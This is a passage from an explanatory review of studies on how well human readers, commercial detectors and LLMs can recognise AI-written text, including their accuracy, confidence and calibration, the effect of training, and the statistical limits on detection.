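In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) tested whether readers notice something that such measurements miss. Twenty-one people wrote short opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot available to help. Tabach warned 12 of them that an AI detection tool would analyse their text. Afterwards, 251 judges read pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one they thought a human had written. The judges didn't know that both writers could have used the chatbot.

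Over 1,999 comparisons, the judges chose the warned writer's piece 54.13% of the time. Yet the two groups' pieces looked similar in vocabulary, sentence length, pronoun use and the amount of text copied from the chatbot. Tabach concludes that the judges were responding to something these features don't measure.

Much of the effect has a simpler explanation. One of the warned writers never used the chatbot, and the judges chose this person's two pieces as human 72% and 76% of the time. Without those two pieces, the warned writers' share falls to 52.1%, and the published counts give a p-value of about .07, so the result is no longer significant. Even that calculation assumes the comparisons were independent, although the same 41 pieces appeared repeatedly.

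The judges may therefore have recognised some human writing. Tabach describes these pieces as personal and full of contractions, the same qualities that misled readers of online profiles. Here they were good clues to human writing, because most of the other pieces contained long passages pasted from a chatbot. The warning may still have had an effect, since several warned writers gave up on the chatbot and no unwarned writer did.

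### How sure are readers?

Some of the first measurements of confidence used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, showed people ten pairs of poems, one by GPT-2 and one by an amateur, and offered money for picking the human one. Participants rated their confidence at 62 out of 100 on average before reading any poems, and then picked correctly 50% of the time.

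Köbis and Mossink count 69% of these participants as overconfident because their confidence ratings were higher than their scores. But the scale ran from "not at all confident" to "very confident", and someone who chooses 62 on it isn't necessarily predicting that 62% of their answers are correct.

The second experiment used a better question. New participants judged ten pairs in which professionals had written the human poems, then estimated how many they had got right, with a bonus for an exact estimate. On average, they estimated 6.0 and got 5.9 right. The paper's claim that people's estimates strongly predicted their scores is doubtful, because the figures look like those of a regression line forced through zero, which would seem strong even if estimates and scores were unrelated.

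The overall overconfidence had disappeared, but it isn't clear why, because the researchers had changed the timing, the question and the payment all at once. Timing probably contributed, since the people who judged GPT-3's tweets also became less confident after trying the task.

Gunser, Gottschling and colleagues (2022), in *The Pure Poet*, measured confidence after every answer. Participants read the opening of a literary text by Kafka, Hölderlin or another German-language author, followed by a continuation. A writing tool based on GPT-2 produced some of the continuations, with limited human editing. The others came from people with a literary background in the first study and from the original authors in the second. Participants were right 59% of the time in the first study and 63% in the second, but were about 75% confident in both.

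The confidence scale started at 50%, which exaggerated the overconfidence, as it did for the teachers who judged ChatGPT's essays. Comparing participants with each other is a better test, and the more accurate ones were hardly more confident than the rest. Differences in accuracy accounted for 2% of the variation in confidence in the first study and 6% in the second.

People's confidence is still a poor guide to their accuracy with text from newer models. The urologists and the recruiters who read cover letters were no more accurate when they felt surer, and the Czech participants who got no feedback were less accurate when they felt surer. Confidence is more informative with pictures of faces, for which *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.38 between people's confidence and their accuracy.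 One possible reason is that a viewer can sometimes point to a definite flaw in a picture, whereas the impression that a paragraph sounds artificial is hard to check.

### Why doesn't experience correct them?

Milička and colleagues point out that people who have never learned to swim usually know that they can't, whereas people who can't recognise AI-written text may not realise it. Hardly anyone has taken a proper test, and in everyday life people rarely learn whether they guessed right. For example, a manager who mistakes ChatGPT's work for an analyst's will probably never find out.

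In their experiment, half of the participants learned the correct answer after every pair. Their average confidence was about the same as the other group's (4.2 and 4.3 out of 7), but when they chose the highest confidence level they were usually right, unlike the other group. Feedback also raised accuracy to 65.1%. A few participants without feedback were repeatedly wrong, presumably because they were following a bad rule and never learned that it was failing.

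When people do find out whether a text was AI-written, the cases they learn about are a misleading sample. Suppose a teacher reads 100 AI-written essays and recognises only the 20 clumsiest, such as those that still contain the chatbot's offer of further help, and those 20 students confess. The other 80 essays pass as the students' own work, so as far as the teacher knows, every suspicion was correct and AI-written essays are easy to spot. None of these experiments tested this explanation. If correct, it would help explain why people in the Czech experiment who often used LLMs were no better at recognising LLM-written text. However, among the reviewers of medical abstracts and stroke essays, those more familiar with AI were more accurate.

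Readers also have fixed ideas about how well an LLM writes. The experienced teachers rarely suspected ChatGPT's weak essay. According to Milička and colleagues' summary, this is because teachers don't realise that an LLM can write below its ability when asked to. A teacher who believes that AI always writes well will confidently attribute a clumsy essay to a student.

### Who gets wrongly suspected?

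Readers also mistake human writing for AI writing. Participants in the study by Gunser and colleagues attributed 34% of the original authors' continuations to AI. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates judged poems by established poets and by an LLM. They labelled 46% of the poets' poems and 48% of the LLM's poems as machine-written.

Readers suspect writing that fits their expectations of AI. Teachers who expected AI to write well suspected good students, and the stroke experts suspected persuasive essayists. Readers of online profiles were more likely to suspect people who made grammatical mistakes or used long words. Because readers' expectations conflict, a writer can't avoid suspicion by writing better or worse.

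Outside experiments, some readers make their accusations in public. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analysed 863 one- to three-star reviews of bestselling books on Amazon. An LLM flagged 38 of them (4.4%) for alleging that AI had written the book, but when Dibia checked these, two did not mention AI. The sample favours harsh reviews that other customers found helpful, so the share among all reviews is probably much lower.

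Of the 36 real accusations, seven included no evidence. Another 19 were based mainly on the style, shallow content or poor writing, all of which are common in books by people. Seven were based on more concrete evidence, such as AI-generated pictures or an author who didn't seem to exist.

At least two accusations were almost certainly false, because the books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT. The authorship of the other books is unknown, so the study can't measure how often reviewers were right, but it does show that some people use "AI-generated" as a general insult for formulaic prose. One reviewer of a security exam guide suggested that the writing was the result of AI, bad editing, or an author whose first language wasn't English.

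A few of these reviewers took bad grammar or editing as evidence of AI, but readers who use LLMs a lot tend to look for good grammar and editing instead. Dibia suggests that cheaper or older models may have written some of the books, which would make errors a more reasonable clue than they seem.

The subject of a book also affects suspicion. Reviewers alleged AI writing in 35% of critical reviews of books about generative AI (13 of 37, all about three books) and in less than 6% for every other category. Readers of AI books may have been right more often, since some of these books were self-published and could well contain AI-written text. But the topic may also make readers think of AI. Among reviews that complained strongly about shallow content, reviewers also blamed AI in 13.0% of those about AI books, compared with 4.4% for books on gardening, history and self-help.

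Dibia proposes that online shops take an accusation seriously only when several reviewers make it independently and cite concrete evidence. The evidence is essential because reviewers can share a false clue, as the readers of online profiles did, and can read one another's reviews.

The accused books ranked no lower on Amazon's lists than the others. This is little evidence of how much an accusation harms a book, because the study included only bestsellers and would have missed any book that suspicion had kept off the lists. Harm to trust is harder to measure. Hancock told Stanford HAI that people normally trust what others tell them, and that large amounts of AI-written text could undermine this.

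Jakesch and colleagues suggest that developers could give their LLMs a recognisable "accent", so that people's intuitions would be right more often. This might protect human writers from suspicion if they didn't pick up the accent themselves, but anyone who wanted to deceive readers would choose a model without one.

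## Can anyone tell reliably: practised readers, trained readers or software?

A few readers recognise AI-written text with very few mistakes, and the best software now detects nearly all English prose written entirely by AI while almost never flagging prose written by people. The clearest evidence of skill among readers comes from people who often write with LLMs. An experiment with translators suggests that professional skill with language does not make up for a lack of that practice. Brief training has produced only modest gains.

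### Five people who write with LLMs

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers, all native speakers of English, to judge 300 non-fiction articles. Half came from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each of these, the researchers had an LLM write another article from the title, subtitle, publication name and a target length. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study.

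The readers judged the articles one at a time, in batches of 60, and never learned which answers were wrong. They earned $2 per article and had to explain each answer in a paragraph, so they couldn't just click through.

Five people read the first batch of articles. Four of them either didn't use LLMs or used them only for tasks other than writing. They called 56.7% of GPT-4o's articles AI-written, but also 51.7% of the human ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.13, the same as the consulting managers'. The fifth reader, who edited LLM-written text every day, made almost no mistakes.

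The top scorer in any group may have been lucky, so Russell and colleagues recruited four more people with similar experience, who did about as well. On average, the five practised readers caught 92.7% of the same GPT-4o articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones, which gives a d′ of about 3.3. They then judged the other 240 articles.

| Judge | AI-written articles called "AI" (of 150) | Human articles called "AI" (of 150) |
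|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Reader 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| Reader 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% |
| Reader 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% |
| Reader 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% |
| Majority vote of the five | 99.3% | 0% |

The readers' majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles, which o1-pro had written and most of the readers judged to be a person's. The majority never mistook a human-written article for a model's, but with only 150 such articles, the true rate of that error could still be as high as about 2%.

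Individual readers were less reliable. On average, they missed 13% of the AI-written articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human-written ones. At those rates, a reader judging 100 articles, 10 of them AI-written, would catch about nine of the 10 and wrongly flag about five of the other 90, so more than a third of the articles they flagged would be human-written.

Voting helped because the readers rarely made the same mistake. If five readers each have a false-alarm rate of 5.6% and their errors are independent, at least three of them will flag only about one human-written article in 600. These readers seemed to rely on different evidence. For example, one paid most attention to how natural the quotations sounded, and another to how well the article flowed.

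Practice with one model didn't always carry over to another. Reader 3 caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles in the first batch and all of Claude's, but only 17% of o1-pro's. This was because o1-pro used contractions and slang, which this reader took as signs of a human writer. Most of the five readers stayed accurate when the researchers altered the AI-written articles to seem human.

#### What the practised readers noticed

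The readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, and originality in 24%. They associated LLMs with words such as "crucial", "vibrant" and "testament", with lists of exactly three things, and with vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that invented experts all spoke in the same formal voice as the article. Journalists repeated "says", while o1-pro tended to vary it with verbs such as "notes" and "explains". Only one reader noticed the names, although about two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude included someone named Emily or Sarah.

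The four inexperienced readers looked at vocabulary too, but they treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. They expected people to write more grammatically than LLMs do, when the reverse is true. They also attributed neutral prose to AI, a poor rule for judging news articles.

The practised readers knew which words language models favour but still made some mistakes, because people also write "crucial" and "delve". When they wrongly flagged a human article, they cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations.

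The task was easier because the LLM had only a title and subtitle to work from. It had to invent facts, names and quotations, and several of the clues came from those inventions. An article that an LLM wrote from a journalist's real notes and interviews would contain fewer of these clues. All the human articles were professionally edited American journalism, so the result may not hold for student essays or social media posts.

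The study also cannot show that writing with LLMs taught these five people what to look for. People who are already good at noticing style may be more likely to become editors. In the Czech experiment, people who often used AI were no better at recognising its writing. But Milička and colleagues asked how often people worked with AI, not whether they wrote with it, and their passages were only about 100 words long.

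### Application statements and survey answers

The two raters of physical therapy applications were also very accurate. Goodman, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Human or Machine?*, mixed 50 personal statements from applicants to a Mayo Clinic programme in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was widely available, with 50 written by Google's Gemini. One rater identified 97% correctly and the other 99%. Their agreement (κ = 0.92) is consistent with four disagreements in 100 statements, which would mean that they never misjudged the same statement.

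Two raters can't show how common this skill is, but guessing could not produce scores like these.

It is less clear why they did so much better than the medical school readers, who were shown AI-written statements based on real applicants' experiences. If Gemini had no particular person to write about, its 50 statements may have been vaguer and more alike, and a rater who read all of them could have learned what they had in common.

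Researchers who run surveys need to spot LLM answers because they can make the results worthless. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy through Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Two researchers read the answers and rated how likely each respondent was to have used an LLM. The two raters agreed far more than the urologists did, scoring 0.72 on a measure similar to κ.

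The survey software also recorded copying and pasting, and one of the last questions was whether the respondent had used an LLM. Of the respondents the researchers suspected, 80% had either pasted text in a suspicious pattern or admitted using an LLM. The researchers did not suspect 11 of the 46 people who had done either.

Nobody knows which respondents used an LLM, so the 80% measures agreement between two kinds of evidence. The researchers had also examined the copying records, which may have influenced their impressions of the prose. Xu and Malkin think that human readers did well mainly because respondents didn't try to disguise their LLM use. Some answers were distinctive. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged respondents named a scientist, and six of those named Alan Turing. Only one of the other respondents chose a scientist, and many named a relative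 or friend.

### Sixty-nine translators and three stories

Farrell (2026), in *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, tested 69 translators, whose work might be expected to help them notice unnatural prose. In Milan, each received three printed short stories in Italian, one published by Alberto Moravia in 1954 and two written by GPT-4o. The translators knew only that anywhere from none to all three might be AI-written. They scored each story from 0 (human) to 10 (machine-generated), without using the internet or consulting one another.

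Of the 68 translators who scored all three stories, 11 clearly and correctly distinguished Moravia's from GPT-4o's two. Another nine distinguished them just as clearly but attributed Moravia's story to a machine and both of GPT-4o's to people. On average, Moravia's story scored 4.8 and GPT-4o's scored 4.2 and 5.6, so the translators as a group considered one of the AI-written stories more human than Moravia's. Professional experience made no significant difference.

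Farrell concludes that the 11 used analytical skill, because he puts the probability of at least that many succeeding by luck at 2.45%. That figure assumes that someone who was guessing would be as likely to call all three stories human, or all three AI-written, as to choose a mixture. But only three translators gave either of those answers. There are six possible mixtures, so if all 68 translators had expected a mixture and guessed, about 11 would have chosen the right answer and about 11 the exact reverse. The comparison is rough, because many translators gave uncertain scores, but 11 right answers and nine reversed ones are weak evidence that any of them could tell.

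The test was also hard because Farrell chose the two AI-written stories that postgraduate translation students had most often mistaken for human ones in his earlier study. He had trained those 23 students to recognise AI-written Italian, but only two did notably well. Half said the training was insufficient. The students had learned to look for certain faults, but they found most of them in the human excerpts as well as the AI-written ones.

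The most reliable clues the translators cited were contradictions in the plot and sentences of unvarying length and structure. Some translators also noticed traces of English, such as "his desk" where Italian would more naturally leave out "his". Correct grammar and emotional tone often misled them. A reader trained to know which clues to trust might therefore do better.

### Does training help?

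Early attempts to tell the two kinds of text apart had little success. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) asked online workers to judge whether a person or a model had written stories, local news articles and recipes, with five texts per worker. Untrained workers were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2, but only 49.9% when it was GPT-3. They focused on spelling, grammar and style, and different workers cited the same feature as evidence for opposite answers.

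The researchers then gave 1,170 new workers one of three short lessons before they judged GPT-3's texts:

- Written advice told them to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style.
- Practice on three example texts gave them the right answer and an explanation after each guess.
- Practice on three pairs of texts, one human and one by GPT-3, came with the same explanations.

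In Clark and colleagues' study, training raised accuracy to 55% at best. Only practice on single examples produced a significant gain, mostly from stories, where accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for news. They suggest that the examples corrected a belief that machines can't write creatively. Advice alone did not significantly improve accuracy, either in their study or a few years later, when German university teachers received detailed instructions.

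Three examples are very few to learn a style from. The Czech participants who received feedback saw the right answer after each of 17 pairs, with no explanation. They were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those without feedback. By the conversion formula, 65.1% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single texts, which is still modest.

That average includes the early pairs, before the participants had learned much. Milička and colleagues estimate that the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair, more than doubling over the session. If the rise had been steady, a group averaging 65% would have started at about 54% and finished at about 75%. The actual rise was uneven, and nobody tested whether it lasted beyond the session or would have continued with more practice.

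Feedback seems to have worked partly by weakening participants' belief that the easier passage was the human one. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were nearly eight times higher when the participant found the human passage easier to read. With feedback, they were about three times higher, so participants still relied on this clue, but less.

Feedback improved calibration, but only partly. Without feedback, the odds of being right fell by about 13% with each step up the seven-point confidence scale. With feedback, they rose by about 9% per step, but this increase was not significant (p = .086), so higher confidence still did not clearly indicate higher accuracy.

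In other experiments, feedback did not help readers tell generated online job profiles from real ones. The generated profiles may have given readers less to learn from because the models had trained on real profiles. Readers also judged the profiles one at a time, while the Czech participants could compare two passages and see how they differed.

*Can Humans Tell?* reports that accuracy on news texts rose over the first 15 to 20 judgements, then fell after about 30, as tired participants increasingly answered "fake". This finding is tentative because the 1,054 participants averaged only about two recorded judgements each. Few can have reached the thirtieth text, and those who did were probably unusually interested or persistent.

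### How accurate are detectors?

Detectors have a poor reputation, partly because of errors made by early ones. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven popular detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and all seven flagged the same 18.

Several early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely each word is according to a language model. LLM text tends to be predictable, but so does prose by people writing in a second language with a limited vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues later built detectors for essays from an American graduate admissions test. These separated human and ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no sign of bias against non-native writers, which suggests that detectors can avoid this bias.

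*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested a newer generation of detectors. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news articles, blog posts, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four LLMs write a counterpart to each. They ran three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, a free detector trained on GPT-2's output, on the human and LLM passages.

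| Detector | Highest false-alarm rate in any genre | Highest share of AI-written passages missed, in any genre and for any LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.75% | 2.0% |
| Originality.ai | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 7.0% |
| RoBERTa | 78% | 51% |

These are the detectors' worst results. Most detectors did worst on short reviews of around 100 words. Pangram wrongly flagged none of the novel excerpts, résumés or blog posts, but a school that relied on the free detector would accuse most of its honest students.

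The table makes all the detectors look better than they would in ordinary use. A detector gives each text a score from 0 to 1, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which a text counts as AI-written. Jabarian and Imas chose the best cutoff for each detector and genre after seeing the results. For Pangram, it was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, and a user with a single text could hardly have guessed those values.

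*Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?*, an article about the audit from the researchers' business school, Chicago Booth, gives higher miss rates for two of the detectors, at 2% to 4% for Pangram and 10% to 40% for Originality.ai. It gives false-alarm rates below 1% for all three commercial products. The difference in miss rates presumably comes from the choice of cutoff.

One of the audit's measures is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI-written passage a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. This doesn't depend on a cutoff, and it can be compared with people's results because it equals how often the detector would be right in the pair format. According to Chicago Booth, the probability was never below 99.8% for Pangram, and it stayed at 96% for GPTZero even on short passages. In the experiments with pairs, no group of human readers averaged more than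 78%.

A detector's score is easy to misread. A score of "98% AI-generated" may be the share of sentences the detector classifies as AI-written, or a measure of how closely the text resembles AI-written examples. Schnell explains that the score is the probability that an LLM wrote the essay only if the detector's makers have calibrated it on texts with a similar base rate of AI writing.

### Asking an LLM who wrote it

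In May 2026, critics mocked the literary magazine *Granta* for asking Claude whether AI had written a short story the magazine had published. Research from the previous two years supported the critics. For example, LLMs had done no better than people at recognising fake product reviews. But Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier models need only one text* that *Granta*'s approach would have worked just a few months later.

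Each LLM was given one document at a time, with no examples of human or AI writing and no internet access, and asked who had written it. The 36,427 documents came from 24 public collections of essays, news, fiction, academic writing and other prose. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by an LLM. Of 9,687 English texts reliably known to be written by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one (0.01%) and Pangram flagged none.

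LLMs have quickly become better at judging whether a person or a language model wrote a text. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right 55% of the time, GPT-5.2, from 2025, was right 75% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. Some LLMs can also recognise one another's styles. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

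This kind of checking is also cheap. Desai and colleagues put the cost of judging 1,000 documents at $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. Five practised readers would cost $10,000 at the rate Russell and colleagues paid.

An LLM can also explain its answer, which lets a teacher or editor check the evidence, but the explanation may be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a person must have written a text because it contained a date from before LLMs were common. Its accuracy on text that AI had written from a person's ideas fell from 80% to 35% when it used this argument.

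#### How far to trust the 97%

One of the 12 authors works for Pangram Labs, which sells the Pangram detector, and another works for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Three others also ran the study of practised readers, for which Pangram and GPTZero gave free access to their detectors. These connections are a reason to look for independent confirmation. Jabarian and Imas, who declare no conflicts of interest, provide some for Pangram, which they also found highly accurate in their 2025 audit.

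The public collections might have been in the LLMs' training data. To test this, Desai and colleagues used 200 stories that appeared after the models' training data ended, and accuracy fell by at most 3.4%. They also tested recent news articles. Among the 812 that Pangram classified as human-written, Gemini flagged 0.5% as AI-written, and some other LLMs flagged up to 5%. Nobody could verify who had written these articles, so some of the flags may be correct.

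The difference between a false-alarm rate of 0.01% and one of 0.5% matters when AI-written texts are rare. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, and catches 97. At a rate of 0.01%, it would wrongly flag about one student, and 99% of its flags would be right. At 0.5%, it would wrongly flag about 50, and only two thirds of its flags would be right.

Mixed text is still harder to identify. When a person had supplied the ideas and an LLM had written or polished the wording, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the AI's part 81% of the time. Some of the misses are hardly failures, because the collections count even very lightly polished text as AI prose. In one collection, the lightest edits changed only about 2% of the words.

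The documents averaged 751 words, so the results provide little evidence about short posts or chat messages. LLMs also tend to be recognisable when they imitate such messages. According to Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *PersonaFactory*, the models typically write like one wordy, well-punctuated user, whereas real people make typing errors, use dialect or skip capital letters. Doan and colleagues built a system that gives simulated users more varied styles. A detector that had learned to expect tidy prose could do much worse on that system's messages.

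### The best that any judge could do

A simple formula sets a limit on every judge, human or machine. When half the texts are AI-written,

best possible accuracy = ½ + ½·TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between the two sources of text. Schnell explains it by imagining a list of every possible text, showing how likely a person is to write each one and how likely an LLM is. The best judge knows the whole list and always names the likelier source. This judge is wrong only when the less likely source happened to write the text, so the errors come entirely from texts that both sources might produce.

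TV is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between the probability that a person writes the text and the probability that the LLM does. It ranges from 0, when people and the LLM write the same texts equally often and the best judge is right 50% of the time, to 1, when they never write the same text and the best judge is always right.

Suppose there are only three kinds of text:

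| Kind of text | Share of human texts | Share of AI-written texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Full of stock phrases | 20% | 40% | 0.2 |
| Containing typing errors | 30% | 10% | 0.2 |

The total variation distance (TV) is half of 0.4, or 0.2, so no judge can be right more than 60% of the time on average. The best judge attributes texts with stock phrases to the LLM and texts with typing errors to a person, and can only guess about plain texts. More experience or a better algorithm would not help, because the texts contain no further evidence.

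Nobody can write out such a list for real prose, but experiments can set a lower bound on TV. When half the texts are human-written and half are machine-written, a judge's accuracy is ½ + ½·(hit rate − false-alarm rate). Since this can't exceed the limit, TV must be at least the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate.

For the first 60 articles in the study by Russell and colleagues, that difference was 5 percentage points for the inexperienced readers and 89 for the practised ones. Both groups read the same articles, so the inexperienced readers missed clues that were there. The journal's experts also missed clues in the stroke essays, which GPTZero classified almost perfectly. Without such a comparison, readers' failure shows much less. People who judged GPT-3's tweets had a difference of zero, which is compatible with any value of TV because the tweets may have contained clues that nobody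 used.

Longer texts usually raise the limit on accuracy. Extra text normally adds evidence, and it can't make the best judge worse, since that judge could ignore it. Suppose each sentence provides a weak, independent clue with a d′ of 0.2. A judge who combines the clues perfectly has a d′ of 0.2 times the square root of the number of sentences, and so would be right 58% of the time with four sentences, 69% with 25 and 84% with 100. Real sentences often repeat the same clue, so accuracy would rise more slowly.

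Readers don't automatically benefit from a higher limit, since the University of Reading's markers flagged none of GPT-4's long essays.

TV also depends on who is writing. Schnell points out that a child in an exam, a novelist and a scientist working in a second language write differently, and that LLMs differ too. A detector that can tell GPT-4o's text from *New York Times* articles may still fail to tell a newer model's text from that of a 16-year-old learning English. Before relying on a detector, a school could test it on essays its own pupils wrote by hand under supervision.

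## How sound are these studies, and what do they show when taken together?

Each of these experiments tested particular readers on particular texts, so none alone can show how well people recognise AI-written text in general. In April 2026 Ramos tried to find out by reviewing recent studies together. The review drew on Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and covered studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people had to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. The search returned 22,541 records, sorted by relevance. Ramos screened the first 1,200, stopped because the last 100 included nothing suitable, and kept 30 studies.

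| What the researchers concluded | Studies | People | Range of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubted that people did better than chance | 17 | 2,285 | 28% to 67% |
| Found that people did better than chance | 6 | 916 | 61% to 100% |
| Drew no clear conclusion either way | 7 | 336 | 54% to 78% |

The table counts researchers' conclusions, and researchers describe similar results differently. The first row includes Fiedler and Döpke's study, although they report that the lecturers they tested did slightly better than chance. It also includes a study of cloned voices, although accuracy in that study was clearly above 50% by Ramos's own calculation. Some of the extreme figures come from tiny studies. The 67% comes from six people judging half-marathon training plans, and the 100% comes from two expert poets who each identified an AI-written poem.

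Ramos also calculated a plausible range for the accuracy found in each study. Four studies supplied two results each, so there were 34 estimates in total. Eight were clearly above 50%. These were all three estimates for voices, three of the seven for images, but only two of the 24 for text. One of the two came from 576 Hungarian readers, who correctly identified the author of narrative texts 66% of the time.

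The average of 58% for documents used to judge competence comes from seven studies with 178 evaluators. The lecturers in Fiedler and Döpke's study and a group of trainee teachers make up 123 of them, so the figure is weak evidence of how well admissions committees or journal reviewers would do.

### Why so few text results are clearly above 50%

Ramos based the ranges on the number of raters because most studies did not report individual scores. For the two raters of physical therapy applications, who were right about 98% of the time, this method gives a range of about 33% to 100%. If we treat all 200 of their judgements as independent, the range is 95% to 99%. The second range is somewhat too narrow, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other, but the first is far too wide.

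With Ramos's method, a study in which people are right 58% of the time needs at least 151 raters for its range to exclude 50%. More than half of the 21 text studies had 21 raters or fewer, and a study with 21 raters would need an average accuracy above 71% to exclude 50%. The count of two in 24 therefore partly reflects how small the studies were, and it doesn't show that readers in the other 22 cases were guessing.

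The four text studies with more than 150 raters are more informative than the smaller ones. People judging restaurant reviews and social media accounts scored at or near chance, and 600 online workers could not distinguish AI-written from human-written texts of various kinds, but the Hungarian readers did better.

Ramos acknowledges that Scopus may miss computer science conferences and papers not yet published in journals. Some of the best human results come from that literature, so the review could understate how well skilled readers do. Its 30 studies don't include Russell and colleagues' study of practised readers or *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), in which 19 people averaged 87.6% accuracy on 16 collections of text in nine languages. All 19 were native speakers, and they included master's graduates, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers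 who worked on LLMs. The researchers chose them to find out how well people can do at best, so the result doesn't describe ordinary readers.

### Other attempts to get an overall figure

Ramos did not combine the 30 studies into a single estimate because their designs differed so much. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis, which uses statistics to average the results of separate studies. It covers 56 papers with 86,155 participants. For text, 15 results gave an average accuracy of 52%, with a plausible range from 37% to 66%. This range is so wide that people might have a useful ability to recognise AI-written text, or might be wrong more often than right.

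Across text, images, audio and video, accuracy was 55.5%, with a range of 49% to 62%. It rose to 65% when people received help such as AI support or training with feedback, though the benefit was greatest for video.

In another widely cited study, *As Good as a Coin Toss* (2025), 1,276 people classified images, audio and video as real or synthetic and were right 51.2% of the time. They correctly identified 64.6% of the authentic items but only 38.8% of those with synthetic content, which gives a d′ of about 0.09 and shows a strong tendency to answer "real". The researchers imitated a social media news feed and didn't tell participants how much of the material was synthetic. They suspect these conditions explain why people did worse with audio and video than in most earlier experiments.

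This study included no written text, so it is only indirect evidence here. People still cite it in debates about text. For example, Creo and Ranganath (2026) cite it in *Show, Don't TELL*, a paper about a text detector, and also point out that newer work on trained and practised readers has challenged the view that people are poor at detection.

*TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026) may provide the best single estimate for ordinary readers and text. It analyses 7,943 judgements by 214 people on 500 texts, half of them written by LLMs, in ten genres. Readers were right about 59% of the time and leaned slightly towards answering "human". Their accuracy is clearly above chance even if each person is treated as a single observation. They did better with structured and factual formats than with more complex genres, and their accuracy also depended on which LLM had written the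 text.

### How the design of an experiment changes the score

The number of texts matters as much as the number of readers, and many experiments use very few texts. Fleckenstein and colleagues tested 289 trainees and teachers on the same two ChatGPT essays. Suppose the hit rates for individual AI-written texts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average for two texts would then typically differ by about 14 points from the average for all such texts, no matter how many people read them. With 250 texts, as in the study by Kalashnikova and colleagues, the typical error would be only about 1.3 points. A small set of texts can make readers seem better or worse than they are, and the usual significance tests don't account for this error if they treat only readers as a random sample.

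Readers are usually less accurate when researchers hand-pick the AI-written texts. Rządeczka and colleagues note that people judging poems in Köbis and Mossink's experiments had particular trouble when a person had selected the best of the AI's output. If a researcher always picks the most human-looking of five texts, and judges this exactly as readers do, the average AI-written text moves about 1.16 standard deviations towards the human ones, which is enough to cancel a d′ of 1. Selection can be reasonable, because someone who wants to deceive readers may also try several versions and use the best. But the result then applies to people who take that care, and text from someone who pastes in the first answer will be easier to detect.

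Some of the supposedly human texts may also be AI-written, especially if they date from after ChatGPT's release. Readers who correctly identify such a text get marked wrong. If *c* is the share of these mislabelled texts, and readers treat them like any other AI-written text, then

measured gap = (1 − *c*) × true gap,

where the gap is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. A reader with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40% has a gap of 20 points. If an LLM wrote a fifth of the "human" texts, the gap shrinks to 16 points and accuracy falls from 60% to 58%. Mislabelling can therefore hide a small ability, but it can't make a very good reader look like a guesser unless most of the human texts are AI-written. Researchers can avoid the problem by using older texts, though an outdated topic may then reveal which texts are human.

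Many experiments use short texts. Some of the social media posts in the study by Chein and colleagues were about 50 words long, according to Temple University (2025). Low accuracy on posts like these is relevant to social media, but we can infer little from it about ten-page reports, which give readers much more text to judge.

Averages can also hide a few skilled readers. If 95 out of 100 people guess and the other five are right 95% of the time, the group's average is 52%. Researchers who report only this average will probably conclude that people can't tell, although an editor could hire the five who can. In *Can Humans Tell?*, people who said they were more familiar with fake news also judged the source of a text more accurately (a correlation of 0.35).

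Opposite biases can cancel out in an average too. The same paper divides its participants into "Skeptics", who distrusted nearly everything they read, and "Believers", who trusted most of it. If half the members of a group each call 80% of the texts AI-written and the other half each call 20% AI-written, the group averages 50% and looks unbiased, even though every member is strongly biased.

### Readers who haven't been told to look

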